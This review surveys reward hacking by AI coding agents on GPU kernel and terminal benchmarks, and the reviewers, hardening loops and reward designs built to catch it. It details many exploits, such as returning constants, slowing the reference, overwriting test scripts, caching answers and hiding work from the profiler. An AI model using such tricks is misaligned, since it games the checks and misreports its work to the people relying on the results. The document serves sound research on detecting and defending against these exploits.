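A reviewer can miss skipped work if it doesn't know how much work the task requires. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a reviewer that receives an estimate of the necessary arithmetic and data movement, along with the shortest runtime physically possible given that work. The experiment ran GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on 59 KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts per task in each setup.

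The reviewer sorts kernels into three groups: no issues, minor issues and gaming. A kernel with a minor issue does the intended work but has a small flaw, such as assuming that its input is contiguous in memory. The researchers kept those kernels and removed the gaming ones, which included kernels that returned a constant, skipped a step or computed only part of the output. The minor-issues group reduces false rejections because the reviewer doesn't have to label every flawed kernel as gaming.

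In one setup, GPT-5.2's average speedup was 2.85 after filtering and would have been 5.34 without it. The researchers attribute most of the difference to exploits. The physical floor on its own caught few of them, because most did not run fast enough to fall below it.

The researchers also found that once one attempt contained an exploit, later attempts tended to copy it. Because the review happened only after the search ended, the agent spent the rest of its budget refining kernels that could not count as valid results. Warning the agent could not replace review. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini not to game the benchmark, the number of flagged attempts fell in two setups and rose in two others, in one case from 50 to 95.

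### Verdicts and failing inputs

A reviewer's verdict is an opinion that someone must decide whether to trust. The reviewer can often provide stronger evidence by writing an input on which it expects the candidate to fail. For the row-selection program, it could submit the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. If the input is valid for the task and the candidate disagrees with the reference on it, the candidate is wrong, whatever made the reviewer suspicious. Du and colleagues had a model write inputs in this way to expose faulty kernels.

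An input that makes the candidate fail is good evidence for rejecting it. If the reviewer finds no such input, that is only weak evidence for accepting the candidate, because it may still have a fault that the reviewer did not trigger.

Some exploits give the right answer on every input, so the harness needs something other than a correctness test to confirm them. *KernelGenBench* (2026) checks whether a candidate uses its own kernel. The harness runs the program once, replaces the kernel in memory with one that does nothing, and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel did not contribute to it. This would expose the version of MobileNetV1 that contained a custom kernel and never called it. The harness has to erase the first output before the second run, or leftover data could make a kernel that did contribute look unused. The benchmark's checks, together with a scan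 for forbidden calls, intercepted 13 submissions when models had one try per task and 30 when they had five.

The table shows how a harness could test common accusations.

| Accusation | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The answer is wrong on some valid input | Run that input through the candidate and the reference |
| The custom kernel has no effect | Replace it with an empty one and compare outputs |
| The candidate only calls library routines | List every kernel that the GPU runs |
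| The candidate returns a stored answer | Change the values at the same memory address |
| The method breaks the spirit of the task | None, so a person has to decide |

### KernelGuard in live competitions

The studies so far tested reviewers on collected programs. The main evidence from a live setting comes from KernelGuard, which protects KernelBot, an open platform where people and their coding agents compete to write fast GPU code. The evaluation code is public, so participants can study it for weaknesses.

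*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes three layers of defence. The first is a set of fixed rules, written by experts, that match known exploits in the source. The second flags runtimes below a physical minimum, with a cautious margin to avoid flagging legitimate kernels. In the third, a model with tools looks for exploits that the first two layers miss. The system turns the model's high-confidence findings into new fixed rules.

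The rules keep review costs down. The three competitions, all run with the chipmaker AMD, received 182,798 submissions in 32 days. At 50 cents per thorough review, checking them all would cost about $91,000. A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run, always gives the same result and lets a person see why it rejected a kernel. But if the model's confident finding is wrong, a rule based on it will repeat the mistake on every similar kernel. Testing each new rule on known honest kernels would catch some of these errors.

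Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were exploits. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were, an 89% fall in the rate. The samples are too large for the drop to be random noise, but it is harder to say how much of it KernelGuard caused.

This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Participants, tasks and the stage of each competition may all have changed between the two periods. Submissions are also not independent, because one agent can submit hundreds of versions of the same exploit. If a few such agents left, the rate could fall sharply even if the others behaved as before.

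The count also excludes undetected exploits. After KernelGuard rejects a kernel, the participant can write a legitimate one or disguise the exploit better, and either choice lowers the measured rate. An audit of randomly chosen accepted submissions would help distinguish the two. If people read 800 of them and found no exploits, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate among accepted submissions was below 0.4%. A stronger test would be to assign participants at random to competitions with and without KernelGuard and audit both groups the same way.

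The rule-based part of KernelGuard is public, so anyone can install it and run it on a kernel before submitting. An optimizer could therefore rewrite an exploit until no rule matches it, much as it could use repeated feedback to work out what a hidden test suite checks. The exploit would still have to get past the physical floor and the reviewing model.

Many systems that write kernels don't use a model to review the code. In a November 2026 comparison, *CompoundingKernel* lists ForgeKernel as using tolerance tests and a ban on passing work to the reference implementation, and CUDA Agent as using automated verification and profiling.

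### False accusations

When exploits are rare, even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false accusations. Let e be the share of candidates that are exploits, a the share of honest candidates that the reviewer flags, and m the share of exploits that it misses. The share of flags that are false is

(1 − e)a / ((1 − e)a + e(1 − m)).

According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found exploits in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%), and its judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of exploits. At those rates, about 70% of the judge's flags would be false. As other defences make exploits rarer, a larger share of its flags would be false. If the same judge reviewed submissions with KernelGuard's later exploit rate of 0.37%, that share would be about 94%.

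Baslak and colleagues' abstract gives no false positive rate for KernelGuard. This is a serious gap, because a rate of even 1% in the later period would have meant wrongly rejecting about 400 honest kernels, more than twice the number of exploits found.

Rejecting a kernel only when two different models flag it reduces false positives but misses more exploits. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, that rule would have passed the eight kernels with incorrect algebra that only Claude flagged. A harness could instead run further tests on any kernel that either model flags, and reject it only if a test or a person confirms the fault.

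### Errors shared by reviewer and optimizer

A model that reviews a kernel it wrote may repeat its own mistake. If it treats an incorrect algebraic step as valid when writing the kernel, it may approve the same step in the review. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but in Zhang and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each flagged an exploit that it had written itself.

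Different models can also share errors when they lack the same information. Many of the judges in EvilGenie missed exploits on one problem that had an incorrect test case. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the tests, so a program written to match the incorrect test looked like an honest mistake. Showing the judges the tests might have helped, but adding more judges would not have.

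A candidate's comments and variable names can also mislead a reviewer, even by accident. Gabor and colleagues note that hidden tests are less vulnerable to this. The same is true of a failing input, because comments don't change what the program returns.

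## Automated attack and repair of the check

When a reviewer rejects an exploit, the hole in the check stays open for the next candidate. KernelGuard closes some holes by turning its reviewer's findings into fixed rules. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026), Zhong and colleagues had language models attack a check, rewrite it after each successful attack, and then attack the new version. This hacker-fixer loop is meant to find the holes before an optimizer does.

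### One iteration of the loop

Three models take part, each in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files.

1. The hacker receives the task, with instructions to get a passing score without doing the work. It has up to three attempts, and each new attempt comes with notes on why the earlier ones failed. If all three fail, the loop stops and records the task as robust.
2. The fixer receives a description of the successful attack and edits a copy of the check to block it. If it decides that the hacker really solved the task, it can leave the check alone.
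3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited check. If it passes, the edit takes effect. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The next iteration attacks the new check, and the process repeats for up to ten iterations. Repetition matters because one task often has several holes. One task required an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions. A patch that blocks one of these tricks still allows the other two.

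Wang and colleagues found that after one round of patching, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again from scratch, the share of tasks it could beat had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Two more rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two. Most of the other benchmarks had basic design flaws that patching the code could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

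### Letting the hacker read the check

Zhong and colleagues wanted to protect against attackers who see only the task, but they let their own hacker read the check's source code to compensate for using a weaker model.

A KernelBench task on average pooling, which averages neighbouring values, shows the benefit of access to the source. The reported speedup is the reference's running time divided by the submitted kernel's, so slowing down the reference also raises it. A hacker that had read the source made the reference do extra work and got a reported speedup of 93,862. Hackers with access found this attack twice, while none of 49 attempts without access did, although the formula is not secret and a model could in principle think of the attack without the source.

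Some attacks are possible only with the source, such as overwriting an internal variable by name. The hacker had instructions to ignore these attacks. The loop also withdrew access to the source after eight iterations, so that the remaining iterations would test the check against the kind of attacker it was meant to stop.

### Sharing patches across tasks

All 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks use the same harness, so a hole found in one task exists in all of them. Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a shared store of patches and told them to contribute only general repairs. When new patches appeared, the other tasks imported them instead of running their next attack. No task could skip an attack twice in a row, so each continued to run its own attacks.

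The store collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final check for task 001, square matrix multiplication, contained 15 of these changes, which came from 13 other tasks, and none of its defences came from task 001's own fixer.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares repair with and without sharing on 256 programming tasks built in eight different ways. When a model worked on each task separately before training began, it fixed nine. When each repair was also applied to tasks with the same structure, six direct repairs fixed 192 tasks. Sharing fixes more because an attacker has to find the hole in only one task per family of similar tasks, rather than in every task. The remaining 64 tasks belonged to two families whose holes the starting model had not found.

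### The KernelBench test

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on the 100 tasks for about 24 hours, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the result with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but only on task 001 because the tasks share a harness.

They asked for nine hinted attacks using each of the 15 publicly reported exploit strategies, which gave 133 usable attacks. For the unhinted attacks, each model made 49 attempts with instructions to cheat but no suggestions. An attack succeeded if the check accepted the kernel and reported at least a 12-fold speedup. A 10-fold threshold would also have counted a few kernels that were fast because they used TF32 mode, which is arguably legitimate. Each model also wrote about 50 honest kernels.

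| Version of the check | Hinted attacks, Gemini | Unhinted attacks, Gemini | Unhinted attacks, Claude | Honest kernels accepted, Gemini / Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Full loop, iteration 2 | 17% | 2% | 2% | 98% / 90% |
| Full loop, iteration 5 | 41% | 61% | 2% | 98% / 92% |
| Full loop, iteration 8 onwards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 92% |
| Source access only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 90% |
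| Shared patches only | 6% | 0% | 6% | 98% / 90% |
| Neither | 52% | 20% | 61% | 98% / 90% |

The rows for the full loop include a later repair to stop false rejections. With neither addition, the loop stopped after two iterations because its hacker found no more exploits, and it gave no protection against Claude's unhinted attacks. Either addition alone eliminated nearly all the successful attacks. With both, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations, a count that includes those spent importing patches.

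The relapse at iteration 5 shows that a check can get worse as the loop goes on. It appears only in the repaired version of the check. The version the loop produced stopped all of Gemini's unhinted attacks, but it also rejected every honest kernel. The loop had probably replaced a sound defence with an over-broad one, so relaxing the new defence let the attacks back in.

The final zeros are strong but limited evidence about these attacks. Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. An exploit with a 5-fold speedup would count as a failure here, though it would beat most legitimate kernels in an ordinary search. The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the check. This is a fair test of attackers who get no feedback, since they would have submitted the same kernels to each version, but it doesn't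 show what an attacker could achieve by revising failed attempts.

The test also provides little evidence about faulty tasks. Four of the 15 strategies depend on quirks of particular tasks, such as a loss that hardly varies with the input. Matrix multiplication has no such quirk, and patching the shared harness would not repair a task that has one.

The final check had six layers of defence:

- The reference and the candidate run in separate processes.
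- The harness saves its own copies of standard functions before it loads the candidate, so later replacements have no effect.
- The candidate can't inspect the code that calls it.
- The harness rejects outputs that put off the computation until later.
- The timer waits for work in every GPU queue, and the number of warm-up runs varies.
- The random seeds are unpredictable.

People had already built most of these defences by hand for other harnesses.

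### Why the hardened check refused honest kernels

When the loop ended, the final check had an attack success rate of 0% and a false rejection rate of 100%. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference implementation in place of a solver model in step 3. Honest kernels usually rely on a PyTorch function that compiles CUDA code supplied with a Python program, but the reference never calls it. A patch to prevent inspection of the harness disabled something that function needs. The reference still passed, so the loop did not detect the problem.

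At iteration 11, a fixer happened to test the imported patches on a small legitimate kernel, saw the kernel fail and narrowed the defence. Acceptance rose to 94% for Gemini's kernels, but only to 22% for Claude's. A second patch ran each timed call in a new thread, which broke kernels that keep their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, as Claude's often did. Later iterations undid the repair by importing the broad defence again from other tasks.

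After the run, the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash the check and an honest kernel that the check had rejected, and asked for the smallest change that would let the kernel pass. The model removed both faulty defences in a single call, though someone first had to notice the problem and supply the example. This change restored acceptance to 98% and 92%, and the attack success rate stayed at zero from iteration 8 onwards.

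In an October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put stricter conditions on each patch. A model reviews the patch, the harness reruns a stored set of honest solutions, and a solver attempts the task without having seen the check. They measured the effect on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 5 solved tasks honestly in 91.2% of attempts with these conditions and 71.2% without them. Attacks by the same model, with access to the source, succeeded in 63.1% of attempts with the conditions and 57.5% without them. Measuring only the attacks would therefore have favored the version without the conditions, which rejected far more honest work.

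Testing a patch on stored solutions is not enough by itself. In an image classifier task, one patch worked with all 11 stored solutions but not with a new one, because it no longer sent the grader a file that the new program needed. The fixer added the file back and kept the new defence.

Lu and colleagues argue that such conditions also make false alarms harmless. If a detector wrongly flags an honest program as an exploit, a patch takes effect only if that program now fails and the known good solutions still pass. No patch can meet both conditions if all honest programs get the same result from the check. In their runs, 448 false alarms led to no accepted patch. On KernelBench, however, the patched check accepted the reference and rejected everything else, including honest programs. The argument therefore holds only if the known good solutions are about as varied as those the optimizer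 will submit.

### Terminal-Bench and the limits of final states

Zhong and colleagues ran the same loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this time with a solver model, and the gains were much smaller.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unhinted attacks that passed | 39% | 17% |
| Hinted attacks that passed | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

The hinted attacks used eight strategies that people had devised, mostly ways of replacing the tools that run the tests. The most successful strategy uses a background program that waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it. It passed in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterwards.

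Some honest attempts failed because the new tests were too narrow. One task asks for a fix to a faulty logistic regression, a standard statistical model. To stop programs from merely reporting success, the fixer compared intermediate values with a reference. This check also rejected legitimate fixes that changed the formula slightly. The solver had passed, but its one solution didn't show that other legitimate solutions would pass too.

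Patches can also introduce new vulnerabilities. When the hacker could not read the check but fixers shared patches, the success rate of hinted attacks rose from 43% to 51%, counting only attacks that a judge model confirmed as exploits. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added scripts that these attacks could take over, and that the fixers had no reason to block such attacks because the hacker never tried them.

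KernelBench is easier to harden than Terminal-Bench because it checks every task the same way, by comparing the program's output with a reference and timing the program. Running the reference gives the expected output for any new input, and a hundred hackers attack the same few pages of code. In Terminal-Bench, each task has its own tests. A shared fix helps with the common parts, such as the script that starts the tests, but not with a test that looks for a line of text and accepts it inside a comment. Wang and colleagues found the same division in their ten benchmarks, where most flaws affected either a single task or every task.

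In some tasks, the final state can't show whether the agent did the work. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. Inside the container, the result looks exactly like ordinary deletion. Another asks the agent to find suspicious network requests by recording traffic, but the agent can write the same report by copying the addresses from the application's source code. To detect these shortcuts, the harness has to observe the agent's work, for example by logging writes to the disk.

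### Whether the hardening holds against stronger models

In the June experiment, a check hardened by Gemini 3 Flash withstood two stronger models that could not read it. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and also let the attackers read the hardened check. They used 53 KernelBench tasks, with GPT-5.6 Terra as both hacker and fixer. Each stronger model had three attempts per task.

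They also split the defence into two stages. Before the loop starts, they move grading to a fresh container, copy only the files the grader needs, and time the kernel from outside its process. Terminal-Bench also grades in a separate container as of version 3.0, and its review of new tasks includes runs by cheating agents.

| Attacker | Can read the check | Original | After separation | After the loop |
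| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 95.6% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 64.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

Separation provided nearly all the protection against attackers without the source, so the loop added little. It hardly helped against attackers who had the source. The loop lowered their success rate by 11 to 34 percentage points, but at least one of their three attempts still succeeded on 75% to 91% of tasks. An optimizer also has the source when the evaluation code is public, as it is on KernelBot. The hardening didn't harm honest work, which passed in 91% to 98% of attempts.

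One of the 53 tasks, which averages a large array, shows why the loop can stop too early. It went through five attacks and five repairs:

| Attack | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| Overwrite the saved reference answers with zeros and return zeros | Copy only the candidate's own file to the grader |
| Read the saved answers | Run the candidate before the reference |
| Alter the reference's code | Run the candidate without permission to change it |
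| Compute properly during the check and return zeros during timing | Check every timed output |
| Compute once and return the stored answer | Use a new input for every run |

The next three attacks failed, and the loop recorded the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 then beat the check by moving the computation to the CPU, where the GPU profiler did not count it. Three failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because an attacker that succeeds one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

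More iterations help, but with diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 with the source succeeded in 96.1% of attempts after separation, 76.8% after two iterations, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. When the hacker in the loop could not read the check, the final success rate was 91.2%, so the hacker's access matters more than a few extra iterations. Collecting up to 15 attacks and then making a single repair left the success rate at 72.5% but cost about a sixth as much, so the gap doesn't prove that alternating attack and repair is the better use of a fixed budget.

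A check hardened by a weaker model can therefore hold against a stronger one that cannot read the check, at least on a shared numerical harness and across the capability gaps tested so far. It has not held when the stronger model can read it. Models newer than these attackers are already in use, and the method does not guarantee that the zeros will last. Zhong and colleagues expect the loop to work best when the hacker and the optimizer belong to the same generation, because they will tend to find the same exploits. A designer would then have to rerun the loop for each new generation of models. In the October experiment, the recorded model fees for one run were $4.42 per KernelBench task.

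## Long searches and training against the same check

The strongest attackers in the October experiment had three attempts per task. A search for a fast kernel may send thousands of candidates to the same check, and a model in training may send more than 100,000.

Suppose that a check wrongly passes one candidate in 10,000, and that every candidate that slips through is an exploit faster than any honest program. A single attempt beats this check 0.01% of the time. In a search through 10,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is

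1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The search keeps the fastest candidate that passes the check. If the check handles 99.99% of candidates correctly and exploits always beat honest programs, about 63% of searches over 10,000 candidates end with an exploit. The figure is 1% for 100 candidates and almost 100% for 100,000. If an exploit beats the best honest program only half the time, 39% of searches over 10,000 candidates still give a false result. To reduce the risk to 1% for a search of that size, the check would have to wrongly pass no more than about one candidate in a million.

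Real candidates are not independent. Most searches build new candidates from the best-scoring ones so far, so one exploit can have many descendants.

Training also changes the model that writes the candidates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several candidates, the harness turns each result into a reward, and an update makes high-reward candidates more likely next time. Suppose one in 10,000 candidates initially contains an exploit that fools the check, and each update after the model finds it doubles the exploit's odds. After 14 updates, more than half of the model's candidates contain the exploit.

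### Gains that vanish outside the test

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by researchers at the company Weco AI, measures the effect of longer searches. The researchers ran search agents for 100 steps on 43 GPU kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests on problems such as scheduling and packing. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all now well behind the best models.

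Each task had a visible score for the agent and a private score for the researchers. For kernels, the visible score was the kernel's speedup on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. For the contest problems, the visible score covered some of the test cases, and the private score covered all of them. The researchers counted an optimization as reward hacking when the visible score improved on the starting point but the private score did not. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations.

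These figures include plain overfitting, such as a scheduling program tuned too closely to the visible cases, so they are not exploit rates. The KernelBench figure can also include sound kernels whose gains are hidden by timing noise because the kernels take up so little of the training time.

The trend over time is more informative about long searches. On KernelBench, the reported figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls this figure the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section describes it as the gap between the success rates on the visible and private scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the 73.8%. The researchers attribute the rise to the early steps finding most of the legitimate gains, after which the search increasingly selects candidates that only look better.

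They also tried having the agent review the search history at certain points and judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, they added its verdict to later prompts. The table shows how often visible gains came without private ones.

| When the agent reviewed its gains | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
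| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings cut the KernelBench rate by about 17 and 19 points. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not, so part of the reduction at 15% may be due to chance. Reviewing each new best score is a more natural rule, but under that rule the ALE-Bench rate rose by 21 points. The review did not change the incentives, because the search still ranked candidates by the visible score.

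### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same team, sets 30 tasks that require much longer programs, from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite that checks each feature separately. A hidden suite tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. SpecBench tests the effect of selecting programs by a correctness check alone, with no reward for speed.

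Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden results, depending on the search method. Weaker models had larger gaps. The gap grew with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 points larger for every tenfold increase in code, although size explains only part of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

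In one run, selection replaced a legitimate program with an exploit. The task was to write a C compiler, and the search method, AIDE, builds on the highest-scoring candidate so far. OpenAI's agent Codex first wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the expected output of each visible test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE kept the table because it selects candidates by their score on the visible tests.

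Such deliberate exploits were rare. The most common fault was that a program's features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test results a reward hacking gap, but much of it comes from unfinished or badly designed software.

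A gap can also come from behavior the visible tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The difference arose mostly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected, and the standard suite contains only valid programs.

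More search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for several agents it widened in the later steps. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

### Agents selected on hidden scores

A September 2026 study from the same company, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, suggests the opposite. In the study, an agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent, including its search method, memory and prompts, but did not change its language model. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

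The researchers then tested three versions on kernel tasks not used in the selection. As in the workshop paper, each agent saw only the isolated kernel's speedup, and the researchers used the finished kernel in training a whole network. They scored 38 kernel-network combinations.

| Agent | Combinations with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Starting version | 55% |
| Best version after 47 rewrites | 39% |
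| Best version after 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Company's own agent, built by people | 39% |

The most likely reason for the different result is that the two loops selected for different things. In the workshop paper, the search kept candidates with the best visible scores. Here, each research agent still worked from visible scores, but the outer loop kept an agent only if its solutions did better on hidden data. Repeated selection can gradually leak information about a hidden test set too, which is why the results on unused tasks matter.

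The evidence is thin. The fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 combinations to 12, and combinations that share a kernel are not independent. The final agent leads the human-built one by three combinations, which could easily be chance.

Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent reminds the model in every code-writing prompt that a private test will score the solution. It also has a rule meant to avoid picking lucky high scores, but the rule never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it on the test runs. One rewrite repaired a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed.

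### Why training favors exploits

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks to write CUDA kernels. A wrong kernel received a reward of 0, and a correct one received 0.3 plus its speedup. A candidate that copied the PyTorch reference therefore received about 1.3.

In early experiments with smaller models, copies of the reference were common. The training method, GRPO, explains why they spread. The model writes a group of candidates for the same task, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This value, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favors each candidate. If 15 of 16 candidates fail and the other is an exploit, the exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whatever the size of its reward. With weaker models, an exploit is more often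 the only candidate in its group that gets any reward.

Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could earn rewards without cheating. They also gave zero reward to any candidate whose code contained certain PyTorch functions or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". Models had used "try" and "except" to fall back on PyTorch when their own kernel failed, and "pass" appeared in candidates that inherited the reference's code. These rules are crude because a legitimate program can contain any of these terms, but false rejections matter less in training than in a competition because the model can learn to avoid the forbidden terms.

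They report no exploit rate before or after these changes. The best evidence comes from *StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Kevin and three versions of another model, Qwen3-32B, on 50 KernelBench tasks. Each model had 15 attempts per task and was told not to copy PyTorch or hard-code the output. Human experts then looked for candidates that did either.

| Model writing the code | Tasks with at least one exploit |
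| --- | --- |
| Kevin | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Qwen3-32B without kernel training | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Qwen3-32B trained on correctness and speed | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Qwen3-32B trained with StitchCUDA's full reward | 8 of 50 (16%) |

On four of the tasks, all 15 of Kevin's attempts were exploits. Kevin's rules clearly did not remove the habit, although it started from a different model, so the comparison can't show how much its training added. The three Qwen versions make a cleaner comparison. Training on correctness and speed alone raised the count from 10 tasks to 16, and the full reward brought it down to 8. (The paper's text gives 10 in place of 16, but its counts for the three difficulty levels add up to 16.)

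### Exploit checks inside the reward

StitchCUDA's full reward has two extra parts. A flag for serious exploits sets the reward to zero. A language model also scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether it avoids cheating, how advanced its engineering is, how much of the task it covers and how well it follows instructions. The scores combine into a number r between −0.5 and 0.5, and a correct candidate without a flag earns

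min((speedup + 0.3) × (1 + r), 5).

A kernel with a twofold speedup can therefore receive a reward from 1.15 to 3.45. The rubric reduces the reward for replacing one trivial operation and leaving the slow part in PyTorch, a change that passes the correctness tests. But the experiment compared the full reward with one based only on correctness and speed, so it can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the rubric. Qwen3-32B was both the scoring model and the starting point for the model in training, so the two may have shared blind spots.

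In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write kernels in Triton and ran the code to check that it used them. An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to code without the marker for a Triton kernel, but its model could satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues' harness records which Triton kernels the program launches. It runs each candidate in both of PyTorch's modes, training and evaluation, because one candidate had skipped the real computation in training mode. A candidate that launches no Triton kernel in either mode counts as wrong.

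During training with this check, the share of exploits among the larger model's kernels fell from about 20% to about 3% on KernelBench's short sequences of operations. On single operations it ended at 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps. The fall from 20% to 3% is the clearest before-and-after figure for any of these training systems, but it seems to count only exploits the check detects, so the share would also fall if the model switched to an exploit the check misses.

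Launching a kernel is also a low bar. In one candidate that passed, the model's own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's time, and PyTorch did the rest. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. They added a profiling reward equal to the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, so that a correct candidate earned

1 + min(speedup, 3) + share of time in its own kernels.

They also dropped every candidate with a share below 30% from the training data, kept every one above 40%, and kept those in between with a probability that rose with the share. Together, these changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

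A model can raise its share by adding useless work to its own kernel. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents this, which is true when the candidate is faster than PyTorch and below the cap, but not when it is slow. Suppose PyTorch takes 1 millisecond and a candidate takes 2, almost all of it in library routines. The candidate's reward is 1.5. If it adds 8 milliseconds of useless work in its own kernel, its speedup falls to 0.1 but its share rises to 80%, so its reward rises to 1.9. It would also now pass the filter on training data. Nothing in the paper suggests that a model found this trick.

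Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, put more of the protection into the surroundings. Their system, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a model on 6,000 tasks with these defenses:

- File permissions stop the agent from editing the scripts that check and time its code.
- The harness blocks calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions while the candidate runs.
- Each candidate has to match the reference on five random inputs.
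- The timer waits for the GPU to finish, makes warm-up runs and averages repeated measurements.
- The agent has no web search.

They also removed training tasks whose output was constant or barely changed with the input, so kernels that write only zeros can't pass. They call this environment "non-hackable" but report no exploit rate. The five random inputs follow KernelBench's procedure, which missed 16.9% of the faults Du and colleagues planted.

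### What a capped reward changes

With an uncapped speedup reward, one false measurement can dominate a whole update. The table shows each candidate's advantage, calculated as in GRPO, for a group of 16 under Kevin's reward. Seven of the kernels are wrong, eight are legitimate with a speedup of 1.5, and one is an exploit.

| Candidate | False 1,000-fold speedup, no cap | False 1,000-fold speedup, capped at 3 | False twofold speedup, with or without the cap |
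| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exploit | 3.87 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| Each honest kernel | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Each wrong kernel | −0.26 | −1.07 | −1.12 |

Without a cap, the update discourages correct kernels almost as strongly as wrong ones. The cap restores that difference, so the model can still learn to write correct kernels. But the exploit still gets the highest reward in the group. A false twofold speedup stays below the cap and is still rewarded more than a correct kernel. When the exploit is the only candidate with any reward, its advantage is 3.87 with or without the cap.

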